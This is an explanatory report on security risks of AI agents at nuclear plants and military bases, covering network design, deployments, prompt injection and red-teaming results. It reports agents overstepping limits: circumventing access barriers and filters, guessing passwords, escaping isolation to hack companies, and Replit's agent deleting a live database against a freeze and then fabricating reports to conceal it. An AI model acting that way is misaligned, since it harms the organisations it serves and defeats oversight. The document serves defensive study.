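# AI agents inside critical infrastructure: security risks and the suspension of IT systems

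## What AI agents do at sensitive sites and how the sites' networks are built

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts and files, without a person directing each step. Nuclear power plants, military bases and other sensitive sites have started to give AI systems access to their computer networks, though only a few of these systems are agents. Site operators have to decide how much access to give an agent and what to do with their own computers if the agent goes wrong. Both decisions depend on which networks the site has, which machines those networks can reach, and what the AI on them does from day to day.

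### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which by itself can only take in text and produce more text. The agent's tools are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as searching a database, running a command or sending an email. Its memory is whatever the software keeps between steps, from a list of what the agent has already tried to notes it will reread next week. Its credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to other systems who or what is asking for access.

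These parts work in a loop. Suppose a plant asks an agent to prepare the repair of a leaking valve. The software gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to search the maintenance records, and the software runs the search under the agent's account and returns the result. The model then requests the valve's drawing and the stock of spare parts, opens a work order, and emails the planner. Nobody sets the order of these steps beforehand. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is done or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. The agent's credentials limit what can go wrong. With read-only access it cannot open any work orders, but if it can open one, it can usually open five hundred wrong ones.

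A chatbot given the same question would return a paragraph about the valve, and a person would open the work order. Many products fall between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot that searches a plant's records before it answers uses a tool, but only to read. Whether the software can change anything matters more for security than what the product is called.

Fixed automation is also predictable and testable in a way that LLM-based agents are not. A controller that closes a valve when the water in a tank passes a set level does the same thing every time, and an engineer can test each branch of its logic in advance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same input does not always give the same response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)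 wrote the guidance with security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its definition of an AI agent also covers systems without an LLM, provided that they make decisions and start actions on their own.

### How a site layers its networks

Information technology (IT) consists of the computers and networks that handle a site's documents, messages, accounts, planning and business records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor or move physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The definition that CISA uses also includes building management, fire control and physical access control, so the door locks of a military base are OT.

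Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe how a site's systems fit together. It sorts them into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table uses a cooling-water pump at a nuclear plant as the example at each level, from the bottom up. The last column gives the established and potential uses of AI that CISA lists for each level.

| Level | What it holds | The cooling pump | AI uses listed by CISA |
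|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | The pump's motor and a vibration sensor on its bearing | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that starts and stops the pump | Lightweight models that detect anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator displays | The screen on which an operator watches the pump's flow | Models that warn of early signs of a fault |
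| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that cover much of the site, including historians (databases of past readings) | Ten years of vibration readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | The work order for a new bearing, and the email about it | LLMs and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data; threat detection |

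The models at levels 0 to 3 are mostly predictive, turning numbers such as vibration readings into a forecast or an alarm. LLMs typically belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the site has exported from its OT. An agent at a plant is therefore most likely to run on the office network, which is also the first place to look for damage.

Real sites are less orderly than the diagram. CISA warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function. A plant that buys such a device may gain a path from level 1 to the internet that its network drawings don't show.

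### Air gaps, one-way links and safety systems

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems. Data crosses it only when a person carries it over on a USB drive or a maintenance laptop, and the known weakness of air gaps is that people do this. Managers also sometimes call a network air-gapped when it is only behind a firewall. Anyone relying on an air gap can check it by asking to see how software updates get across.

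A strict air gap is also inconvenient, because engineers want the pump's vibration readings at their desks. One-way data transfer gives them the readings without opening a route back into the OT network. The usual device is a data diode, which has a transmitter on the OT side, a receiver on the IT side and no hardware for sending data back. A firewall can enforce a similar rule in software, but a mistaken setting can undo it. CISA and its partners favour designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI. An agent at level 4 that reads the pump's data through a diode cannot use that link to stop the pump, but it can still wrongly report that a failing bearing is sound, and an engineer may believe the report.

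Nuclear plants have a further layer of defence, the reactor protection system, whose only job is to shut the reactor down. It inserts the control rods when a measurement such as pressure or neutron flux passes a fixed limit. Several redundant channels measure the same quantity and vote, so one faulty sensor can neither force a shutdown nor prevent one. Designers keep the system independent of the equipment used for normal operation, and losing the office network should not affect it. CISA advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments."

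This is how designers intend a site to work. Intruders have reached the outer layers before, including the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant in 2019. Evidence is a better guide than diagrams to how well the inner layers hold.

### What US nuclear plants have deployed

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, reported in October 2026 that nearly the entire US fleet of 94 nuclear reactors had that year received an offer to integrate AI into its operations, and that most had accepted. The operations in question are those of the company's offices. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length, including its statement that the language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

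One of the two main products is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped to develop it, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The first of its two assistants, the Knowledge Assistant, answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The second, the Operating Experience Assistant, searches for earlier events that resemble the user's problem, matching them by meaning and context so that an engineer doesn't have to guess the words another plant used. Atomic Canyon is developing more assistants, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Constellation Energy tested NIVA in a six-month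 pilot.

NIVA answers questions, and none of its published functions lets it open a work order or change a setting. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a set of EPRI slides by Austin (2026), lists knowledge retrieval, decision support and safety compliance among the tool's aims. Atomic Canyon's chief executive told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the purpose is to help workers do more, never to replace them. The company describes the launch as "fleetwide availability", meaning that plants belonging to the industry groups can have the tool, but this is little evidence of how many engineers use it. iGrow News' *Nuclear & Fusion Partnerships* reports that Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting feature later in 2026, which may bring the tool closer to the equipment.

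The same kind of work began first at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, where the utility PG&E started using generative AI on site in November 2024. According to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM, the system, Neutron Enterprise, scans old paper documents into text and searches them, and PG&E hoped it would cut searches from hours to seconds. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) found that the plant used AI only to comply with regulations, though some state lawmakers already wanted guardrails for future uses.

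The other main supplier is Nuclearn, whose cofounder compares its product to a "ChatGPT for nuclear". Its software searches a plant's records, speeds up filings to the federal government and finds how staff previously solved a problem. *Spectrum* gives the company's figure of more than 65 US partners. A year earlier, the company claimed more than 65 reactors worldwide, according to De Chant (2025), *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*. It is hard to tell how widely plants use the software, because both figures come from the company and one counts partners while the other counts reactors.

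Nuclearn's software also helps sort defect reports, a use that deserves more attention than search. Plants write a condition report for every problem anyone notices, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reading these reports, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, which also describes MIRACLE, a tool that Idaho National Laboratory built for the same task. A program that ranks the reports doesn't operate plant equipment, but it does decide which problems look urgent, so a leak it wrongly ranks as minor will wait longer for someone to review it.

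### What the US military has deployed

The military has gone further with what it calls agents. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force sends small teams to live with units and build tools for them. Its lead, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, said on 6 November 2026 that one team had worked in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. He said the team had built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The teams build on existing platforms: GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI to Pentagon staff, the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data, and the War Data Platform.

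The only evidence for the 85 percent saving is Hetrick's own word, and his team built the tool. In MeriTalk's account, he did not name the workflow or say whether the agent changes anything on a network or only drafts text for the cyber officers to check. For a security assessment, whether it makes changes matters far more than the hours it saves. Hetrick's task force also built a Spot Report Agent for the White House's World Cup task force, and he says it shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. By contrast, when a recruiter asks an Army chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs, the chatbot answers from a collection of approved guidance and the recruiter processes the waiver.

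AI tools that only answer questions also pose a risk, because they need access to a lot of information to be useful. CISA counts network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety-related documents among the OT data that attackers value most and for longest, and a search assistant at a plant may well hold all of them. At the event where Hetrick spoke, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical military example that today's chatbots are already capable of. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected. When someone asks it which units will struggle in the next 60 days, it writes an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained.

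### The distance to an autonomous plant or base

No public report describes an AI agent controlling a commercial reactor or a military base. In September 2025 De Chant wrote, "No one is proposing to let an AI run a reactor." The deployments above find documents, rank reports, draft text and speed up particular office tasks.

That sentence is out of date as a description of proposals. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a plan called ADANES, which Zaremba (2026) describes in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* as a five-layer AI system meant to control reactors from design to decommissioning. In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia are working on Prometheus, which the magazine POWER presents as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg,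 other changes* describes the project more modestly, as a three-year effort to build a platform that speeds up manufacturing, construction, licensing and operation. Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, has gone furthest, with a slide that put human intervention during normal operations at under five percent, according to the 404 Media report *Atoms for Algorithms*.

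These are all plans, and regulators have fallen well behind them. In April 2026, an international project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reported on its first cycle of work on AI, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The participants had worked through a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, which is far short of controlling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is still working out how to treat plants that use AI. Its inventory of its own AI uses has four entries, including Microsoft's office assistant.

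AI has moved fastest on paperwork. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that in a department experiment, AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that takes a team four to six weeks. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission official said in the same month that the agency's experts always check what AI produces. Those checks will be harder to keep up as AI produces more.

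Plants and bases have run few true agents, and none for long, so there is almost no history of how agents behave there. Evidence about what they can break has to come from tests and from other industries, where agents already have accounts with permission to make changes.

### Whose agent it is

Talk of "AI inside a nuclear plant" runs together three situations that call for different responses.

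When a site deploys an agent, it issues the agent's credentials and can revoke them. It can usually read a log of what the agent did, and it knows whom to ask about it. The danger is that the agent's access is legitimate, so nothing looks wrong when an authorised account deletes a file it has permission to delete.

An attacker's AI agent has access that the site did not issue, and the site cannot switch the agent off because it runs on somebody else's computers. Defenders can only close the route it used to get in, and they should expect the attacker to look for another.

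A stray agent belongs to an organisation that never meant it to touch the site. Tidy (2026), in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*, reports that hundreds of agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and coordinated hacks on several companies. No human attacker had picked those targets. Unlike the victim of a criminal, the victim of a stray agent can call the agent's owner, if it can work out who that is, and the owner has strong reasons to help. The episode shows that stray agents exist and can break into networks, but because the companies were not nuclear or military sites, it does not show that an agent could get into a plant with a well-separated network.

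An attacker may take over a deployed agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. AI can also arrive without anyone deciding to deploy it. Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent, speaking at the same event as Hetrick, described a hospitality firm whose human resources staff sent sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had added Meta's AI. The firm had approved WhatsApp but never the AI. A list of a site's agents therefore has to include the AI features inside products the site already has.

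### Suspension, isolation and outage

Suppose an agent on a plant's office network starts deleting maintenance records. The staff can isolate the maintenance system, which means cutting its outside connections while leaving it running. Planners in the same building may still use it, but if the agent runs on a machine within the isolated section, it may continue deleting records.

The site can instead suspend its IT, which means deliberately switching off or disconnecting all or most of it, including email, planning and records. This stops any agent running on the site's own machines, along with the work staff do on them. An agent running on a supplier's cloud servers loses its access to the site but keeps running and keeps any access it has to outside services.

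An outage is any unplanned loss of IT. The agent's deletions could cause one, as could a faulty software update or a flooded server room. An outage and a suspension affect a maintenance planner in much the same way, since both cut off work orders and email, so ordinary outages can serve as evidence of the effects of a suspension. The comparison is imperfect because in a suspension someone chooses the time, warns the staff and decides which systems to shut down first.

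None of these events shuts the reactor down by itself. The reactor's controls and protection system are on the OT side and should keep working, although the plant may not be able to operate for long without its records and messages. At a nuclear plant, "outage" normally means a planned shutdown of the reactor for refuelling, so an emergency procedure should always use the full term "IT outage" to avoid confusion.

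## How an agent with legitimate access can damage IT systems

An agent that a site deploys already has an account on the site's network, so it can do damage without breaking in. An attacker may trick it, steal its credentials or tamper with one of its tools. Even without an attacker, it may misread an ordinary instruction. The fullest official account of these dangers is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the five, announced the guidance on 1 May.

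The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from what an agent is allowed to do. Design and configuration risks come from how engineers set it up. Behaviour risks come from what the agent does with its access, including what an attacker gets it to do. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted.

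The groups overlap because most damage needs a fault from more than one of them. For example, an attacker's hidden instruction is a behaviour risk, but it can't delete anything through a read-only account. The agencies also discuss compromised third-party components under both design and structure. They give illustrative scenarios and describe few warning signs, so the first visible sign of each kind of damage mostly has to be inferred from how the damage unfolds.

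### Excessive privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a user or agent gets only the access its task requires. Organisations break it with agents mainly for convenience, because an agent that is often denied access is not much use. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

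Without any hacking, someone can use a trusted agent to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. This is called the "confused deputy" problem. Suppose a contractor at a nuclear plant is not allowed to open the site's security drawings but can send requests to a maintenance agent whose account can open them. If the software checks only the agent's permission and not the contractor's, the agent will fetch the drawings for the contractor.

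When an agent misuses its legitimate access, the first sign is likely to be a result that no authorised person asked for, such as a payment that the finance office can't match to any request. The access log is less likely to reveal the misuse, because it shows an authorised account opening a file it is allowed to open.

### Stolen agent credentials

The agencies say that attackers can steal an agent's keys or tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. An attacker with a stolen key or token can use the agent's account without going through the model, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers no protection against this kind of attack.

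Misuse of an agent's account may go unnoticed for a long time, because tools that watch for unusual behaviour treat heavy activity on that account as normal. The first sign may be that the database records activity from the account at a time when the agent's own log shows no task. If four agents share a key, the database log can't show which of them acted, and cancelling the key stops all four.

### Compromised third-party components

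Most organisations install some of an agent's tools as outside packages, which often run with the agent's access. An attacker who alters a package at its source can reach every organisation that installs the update. The agencies describe a customer-support agent with a scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the component can call functions that should need a fresh check each time. The network is also poorly segmented, so the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

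Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which covers a report by the software security project OWASP, describes two real attacks of this kind. In March 2026 a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The publisher of another package, postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that sent data out, so a careful review at the time of purchase would have found nothing wrong.

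A plant that waits a few days before installing updates would have avoided the three-hour window, though its supplier might not have. The first visible sign is usually a connection from the agent's server to an unfamiliar address, or a warning from someone else who has already found the problem.

### Prompt injection

According to OWASP's report, the root cause of prompt injection is that a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and any document it reads as one stream of text. There is no reliable way to mark part of that stream as commands and the rest as data.

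An injected instruction can sit in an email, a web page or a supplier's manual. The agent reads it during an ordinary task and carries it out using its own access rights. In one case, a malicious entry on the software platform GitHub hijacked an agent and extracted data from private code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026).

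An agent is most exposed to data theft when it can read private data, takes in material from outsiders and can send data out. The researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports an independent assessment that found it in 98 of 100 commercial agents. At a plant, the outside material would include contractors' reports and vendors' emails, which a maintenance agent can hardly work without.

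An agent's reply to the user may look normal even when the agent is damaging a system. The earliest sign is then an action in its tool-call record that the task didn't require, and somebody has to read the record to find it.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The security firm Gray Swan held a public competition to measure this, sponsored by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, across 41 simulated tasks. In one task, an assistant was checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email. The attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most tasks, a program checked whether the agent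 had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's reply concealed that action.

About 3% of the hijacking attempts in the Gray Swan competition succeeded. They succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email and payment functions (4.8%) than against agents that wrote code (2.5%). An earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also had a success rate of a little over 3%, but its tasks and rules were different, so the similar figures don't show that models had failed to become more secure. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that every model in the Gray Swan competition was hijacked at least once and that more capable models were not always harder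 to hijack.

Newer models do better. The table compares the competition's results with those of later tests. These include Anthropic's figures for Gray Swan's benchmark, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for an agent that operates a screen with mouse and keyboard come from VentureBeat. Where an attacker gets more than one attempt, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeds.

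| Test | Model (maker) | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1 | 8.5% |
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's figures | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 | 27.0% |
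| Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's figures | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 15 | 8.5% |
| Screen-operating agent, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1 | 17.8% |
| Screen-operating agent, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 200 | 78.6% |
| Screen-operating agent, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 200 | 57.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one company's figures and 27.0% in the other's. That gap is too large for the table to be a reliable way to rank Astra against Opus 5.

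Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, but by less than the success rate of a single attempt would imply. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But more than a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others. The setting matters just as much, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A site therefore learns more from testing its own agent on its own tasks than from any published average.

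The companies' own tests show the sharpest improvement. In its safety report, or system card, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives a 3.7% success rate for prompt injection attacks on the model when it works in a web browser without added safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own software, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In OpenAI's internal test of injected instructions, Astra failed about 0.2% of the time, compared with nearly 4% for Sol.

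These rates don't measure the probability of a breach at a real site. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same caution about OpenAI's figures. The competition was easy for attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An outsider attacking a base would have to find out which tools its agent has. But people may not be the best attackers. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

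Buyers should also be wary of claims that a product has survived thousands of attacks. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

### Misread and over-pursued goals

An agent can do damage without an attacker influencing it. Its instructions may be vague, or they may set a target that it can reach in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. The harm comes weeks later, when an intruder uses a flaw that one of those updates would have closed. Until then, the only visible sign is a suspiciously perfect uptime figure.

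OpenAI tested how often its models cause unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in simulated offices with messaging, email and sales software. The tests used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. In a separate test that began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures and left out the safeguards it usually places around the models, so everyday rates should be lower.

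Anthropic's monitoring of its internal work with Opus 5 found attempts to get round network restrictions or safety filters in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. At that rate, an agent that produces a thousand responses a day would make such an attempt at most about once every ten days on average. During one evaluation, an early version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A site could spot this quickly because a burst of failed logins from a machine account is unusual.

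### Errors that spread between agents

Sites that use several agents often connect them so that one works from another's output. Suppose a plant has one agent that ranks condition reports, a second that schedules repairs and a third that orders parts. If the ranking agent marks a leaking pipe as minor, the scheduling agent puts the repair off for months and the ordering agent orders no parts for it. An engineer who checks the schedule against the parts list won't see a discrepancy, because both are based on the same wrong ranking.

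In the agencies' scenario for structural risk, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep revising their plan and handing each other unclear tasks. Requests pile up until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, agents invent the missing results, and the next agents accept them as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, and its harmful instructions spread to the others. The first sign here is a rise in the number of tool calls and messages, which is easy to measure and comes before anything breaks.

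Some models follow other agents' instructions far more readily than others. OpenAI tested this after its agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. It set up a simulated message board with posts urging agents to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. There is less evidence on how agents handle each other's honest mistakes. Internal reports at Anthropic suggested that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them, and the company says it has not yet analysed such settings properly.

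How far an error can spread is a particular concern in the military. About 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a US network for classified intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov, Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that without clear limits on autonomous systems, the actions of one could affect every connected network.

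### Damage that nobody can explain

Accountability risks make other kinds of damage last longer, though they cause none directly. When several agents share a task such as updating records, each keeps its own partial log, and an agent may start further agents that the operators never see. The agencies add that an agent's varying responses can make a fault hard to reproduce. The problem tends to surface first during an investigation, when nobody can say who ordered a change.

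If a site's staff know which agent deleted records, they can stop that agent. If they can't tell, they may have to stop every agent that could have done it, or cut off the whole system that held them.

### A patching agent on a base's maintenance network

The agencies' scenario for behaviour risks combines several of these faults. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it write access across the file system of every device. An insider asks it to apply a security patch on all the machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent carries out both requests, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

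Suppose this agent works on the maintenance network of a military base, where 200 computers hold the repair records of vehicles and generators. Each computer's firewall logs the connections it allows and blocks. For two weeks, a clerk has been copying repair schedules to a machine that shouldn't receive them, and the logs show every transfer. The clerk's account can't alter the logs, so the clerk sends the request through the ordinary help-desk form.

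The agent patches the 200 computers, deletes the logs and closes the ticket. The patching report shows 200 successful installations. The record of the agent's actions, if the base keeps one, shows an authorised account deleting files it has permission to delete. Nothing looks wrong until Friday, when an analyst opens the firewall logs and finds that they all begin on Tuesday afternoon. If the base kept no copies elsewhere, it can no longer find out what the clerk took.

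The agent's write access to the firewall logs was the one permission that made the harm possible. Patching requires write access to program files, but not to the logs. Without access to the logs, the same request would still have patched the 200 computers, but the 200 deletions would have been refused, and the refusals would have led directly to the clerk's ticket.

The base could instead have made the agent check who was asking. That would have stopped the clerk, but it would not have prevented the deletion if an authorised administrator had written "clean up" and meant "compress". A model that is better at recognising suspicious requests would catch only some of them. Withholding permission to delete logs works whoever asks and however they word the request, provided that the agent can't change its own permissions. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs,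 and that a person review any request to delete them.

The excess access is a privilege fault and the missing check on the requester is a design fault, although the agencies classify the scenario under behaviour. Losing the logs also creates an accountability problem, because they were the evidence.

### How an agent differs from an insider and from malware

The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat". The comparison holds for access, since employees and agents both start with valid accounts. Malware usually has to steal an account or exploit a flaw first, and many defences are designed to detect those steps, but they are not triggered when the patching agent logs in as usual.

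An agent is much faster than an employee, though no faster than malware. A clerk with the right permissions would need hours to delete the logs on 200 computers by hand, and in that time a colleague might notice or the clerk might reconsider. In the assessment of 100 commercial agents, 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to respond. If an alert takes ten minutes to reach a duty officer, that is soon enough for most employees, but an agent that needs only two minutes will already have finished.

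Antivirus software recognises much malware because the same code appears on many machines. A harmful instruction to an agent is harder to recognise this way because it can be a polite sentence that an attacker can reword endlessly. The agent's behaviour also varies, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later than it would be for an ordinary program.

The difference in logs may be the hardest to deal with. An employee who opens 5,000 files at three in the morning stands out, but an agent may do that every night as part of its job. The agent's log entries also carry its own name even when someone else gave the instruction, which is how the procurement agent's actions in the agencies' scenario went unnoticed for so long.

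In some respects an agent is easier to handle than a disloyal employee. A site can record everything the agent reads and does, rerun it on a copy of the network, and withdraw its access at any time without a disciplinary hearing. These advantages depend on preparation. The same assessment found that 37% of the agents kept good logs, which help investigators after an incident, but had weak defences against the harm itself.

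### Old faults and new ones

An experienced security officer might reply that little of this is new. Organisations have long given accounts too much access, lost passwords and installed tampered software. Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the case of a program that overwrote a company's billing records because a user without permission to change them had named that file as the program's output file.

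The agencies largely agree, regarding AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and advising organisations to manage the risks within their existing cyber security frameworks, using established methods such as access management, monitoring and incident response. The patching agent case supports this advice, because a kind of file permission that has existed for decades would have prevented all the harm. A plant that separates its AI security office from the people who manage its accounts is likely to miss this sort of fault.

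The reply is weaker on prompt injection. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation yet. Training has made injection succeed less often in tests, but an attacker can keep trying, so a site can't treat a low success rate as a fix.

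Unneeded permissions also become more dangerous when an agent over-pursues its goal. Most ordinary programs have some permissions they don't need, and these often do no harm for years because the program's code never uses them. A conventional program that gets an "access denied" error stops or tries again, but an agent may look for a way around it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in most of OpenAI's tests, and could use any spare permission in its account to do so.

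## Recorded cases of agents exceeding their limits

Only a few publicly recorded cases involve an agent doing harm outside a simulation. In two of them, the agent reportedly harmed the organisation using it, a risk that a plant or base also takes when it deploys its own agent. In the rest, agents running inside AI companies got into other organisations' systems. The victims were software companies, AI companies and a government health service.

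### The Replit database deletion

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building with it. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. According to his account on SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

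Both Replit and Lemkin confirm the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the live database and that this "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin was working with the agent himself, and when he questioned it, it described what it had done.

Lemkin recovered the records, although the agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function. Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion (SFist, 2025). Someone who believed the agent could have given up on records that still existed, so a site should check the extent of any damage without relying on the agent that caused it.

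The agent's widely quoted explanation that it "panicked" is not reliable evidence of why it acted. A language model produces an explanation of its actions the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may have little to do with the cause.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The agent was working on a development version of the app that shared a database with the live one, so it could delete live records regardless of what Lemkin told it. He writes that he had never imagined the two versions would share a database. Replit has since separated the databases and by default keeps the agent out of the live one. Lemkin was experimenting without a professional developer, and a plant's IT department would probably have separated the databases from the start, though professionals also get permissions wrong.

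### The AWS interruption

One service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, was interrupted in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four unnamed people, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

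Amazon confirms the interruption but disputes the cause. In its public reply, it blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

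According to The Decoder, the newspaper also described a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company.

The December interruption is therefore certain, but its reported 13-hour length and Kiro's decision come from anonymous sources. The second incident is too disputed to count as evidence. In its written reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the changes. The two accounts of December are compatible, since Kiro may have had more access than its task required. "User error" may well be accurate, but a person with the same role might have hesitated before deleting a live system. Amazon's remedy was to require a second person to review access to live systems.

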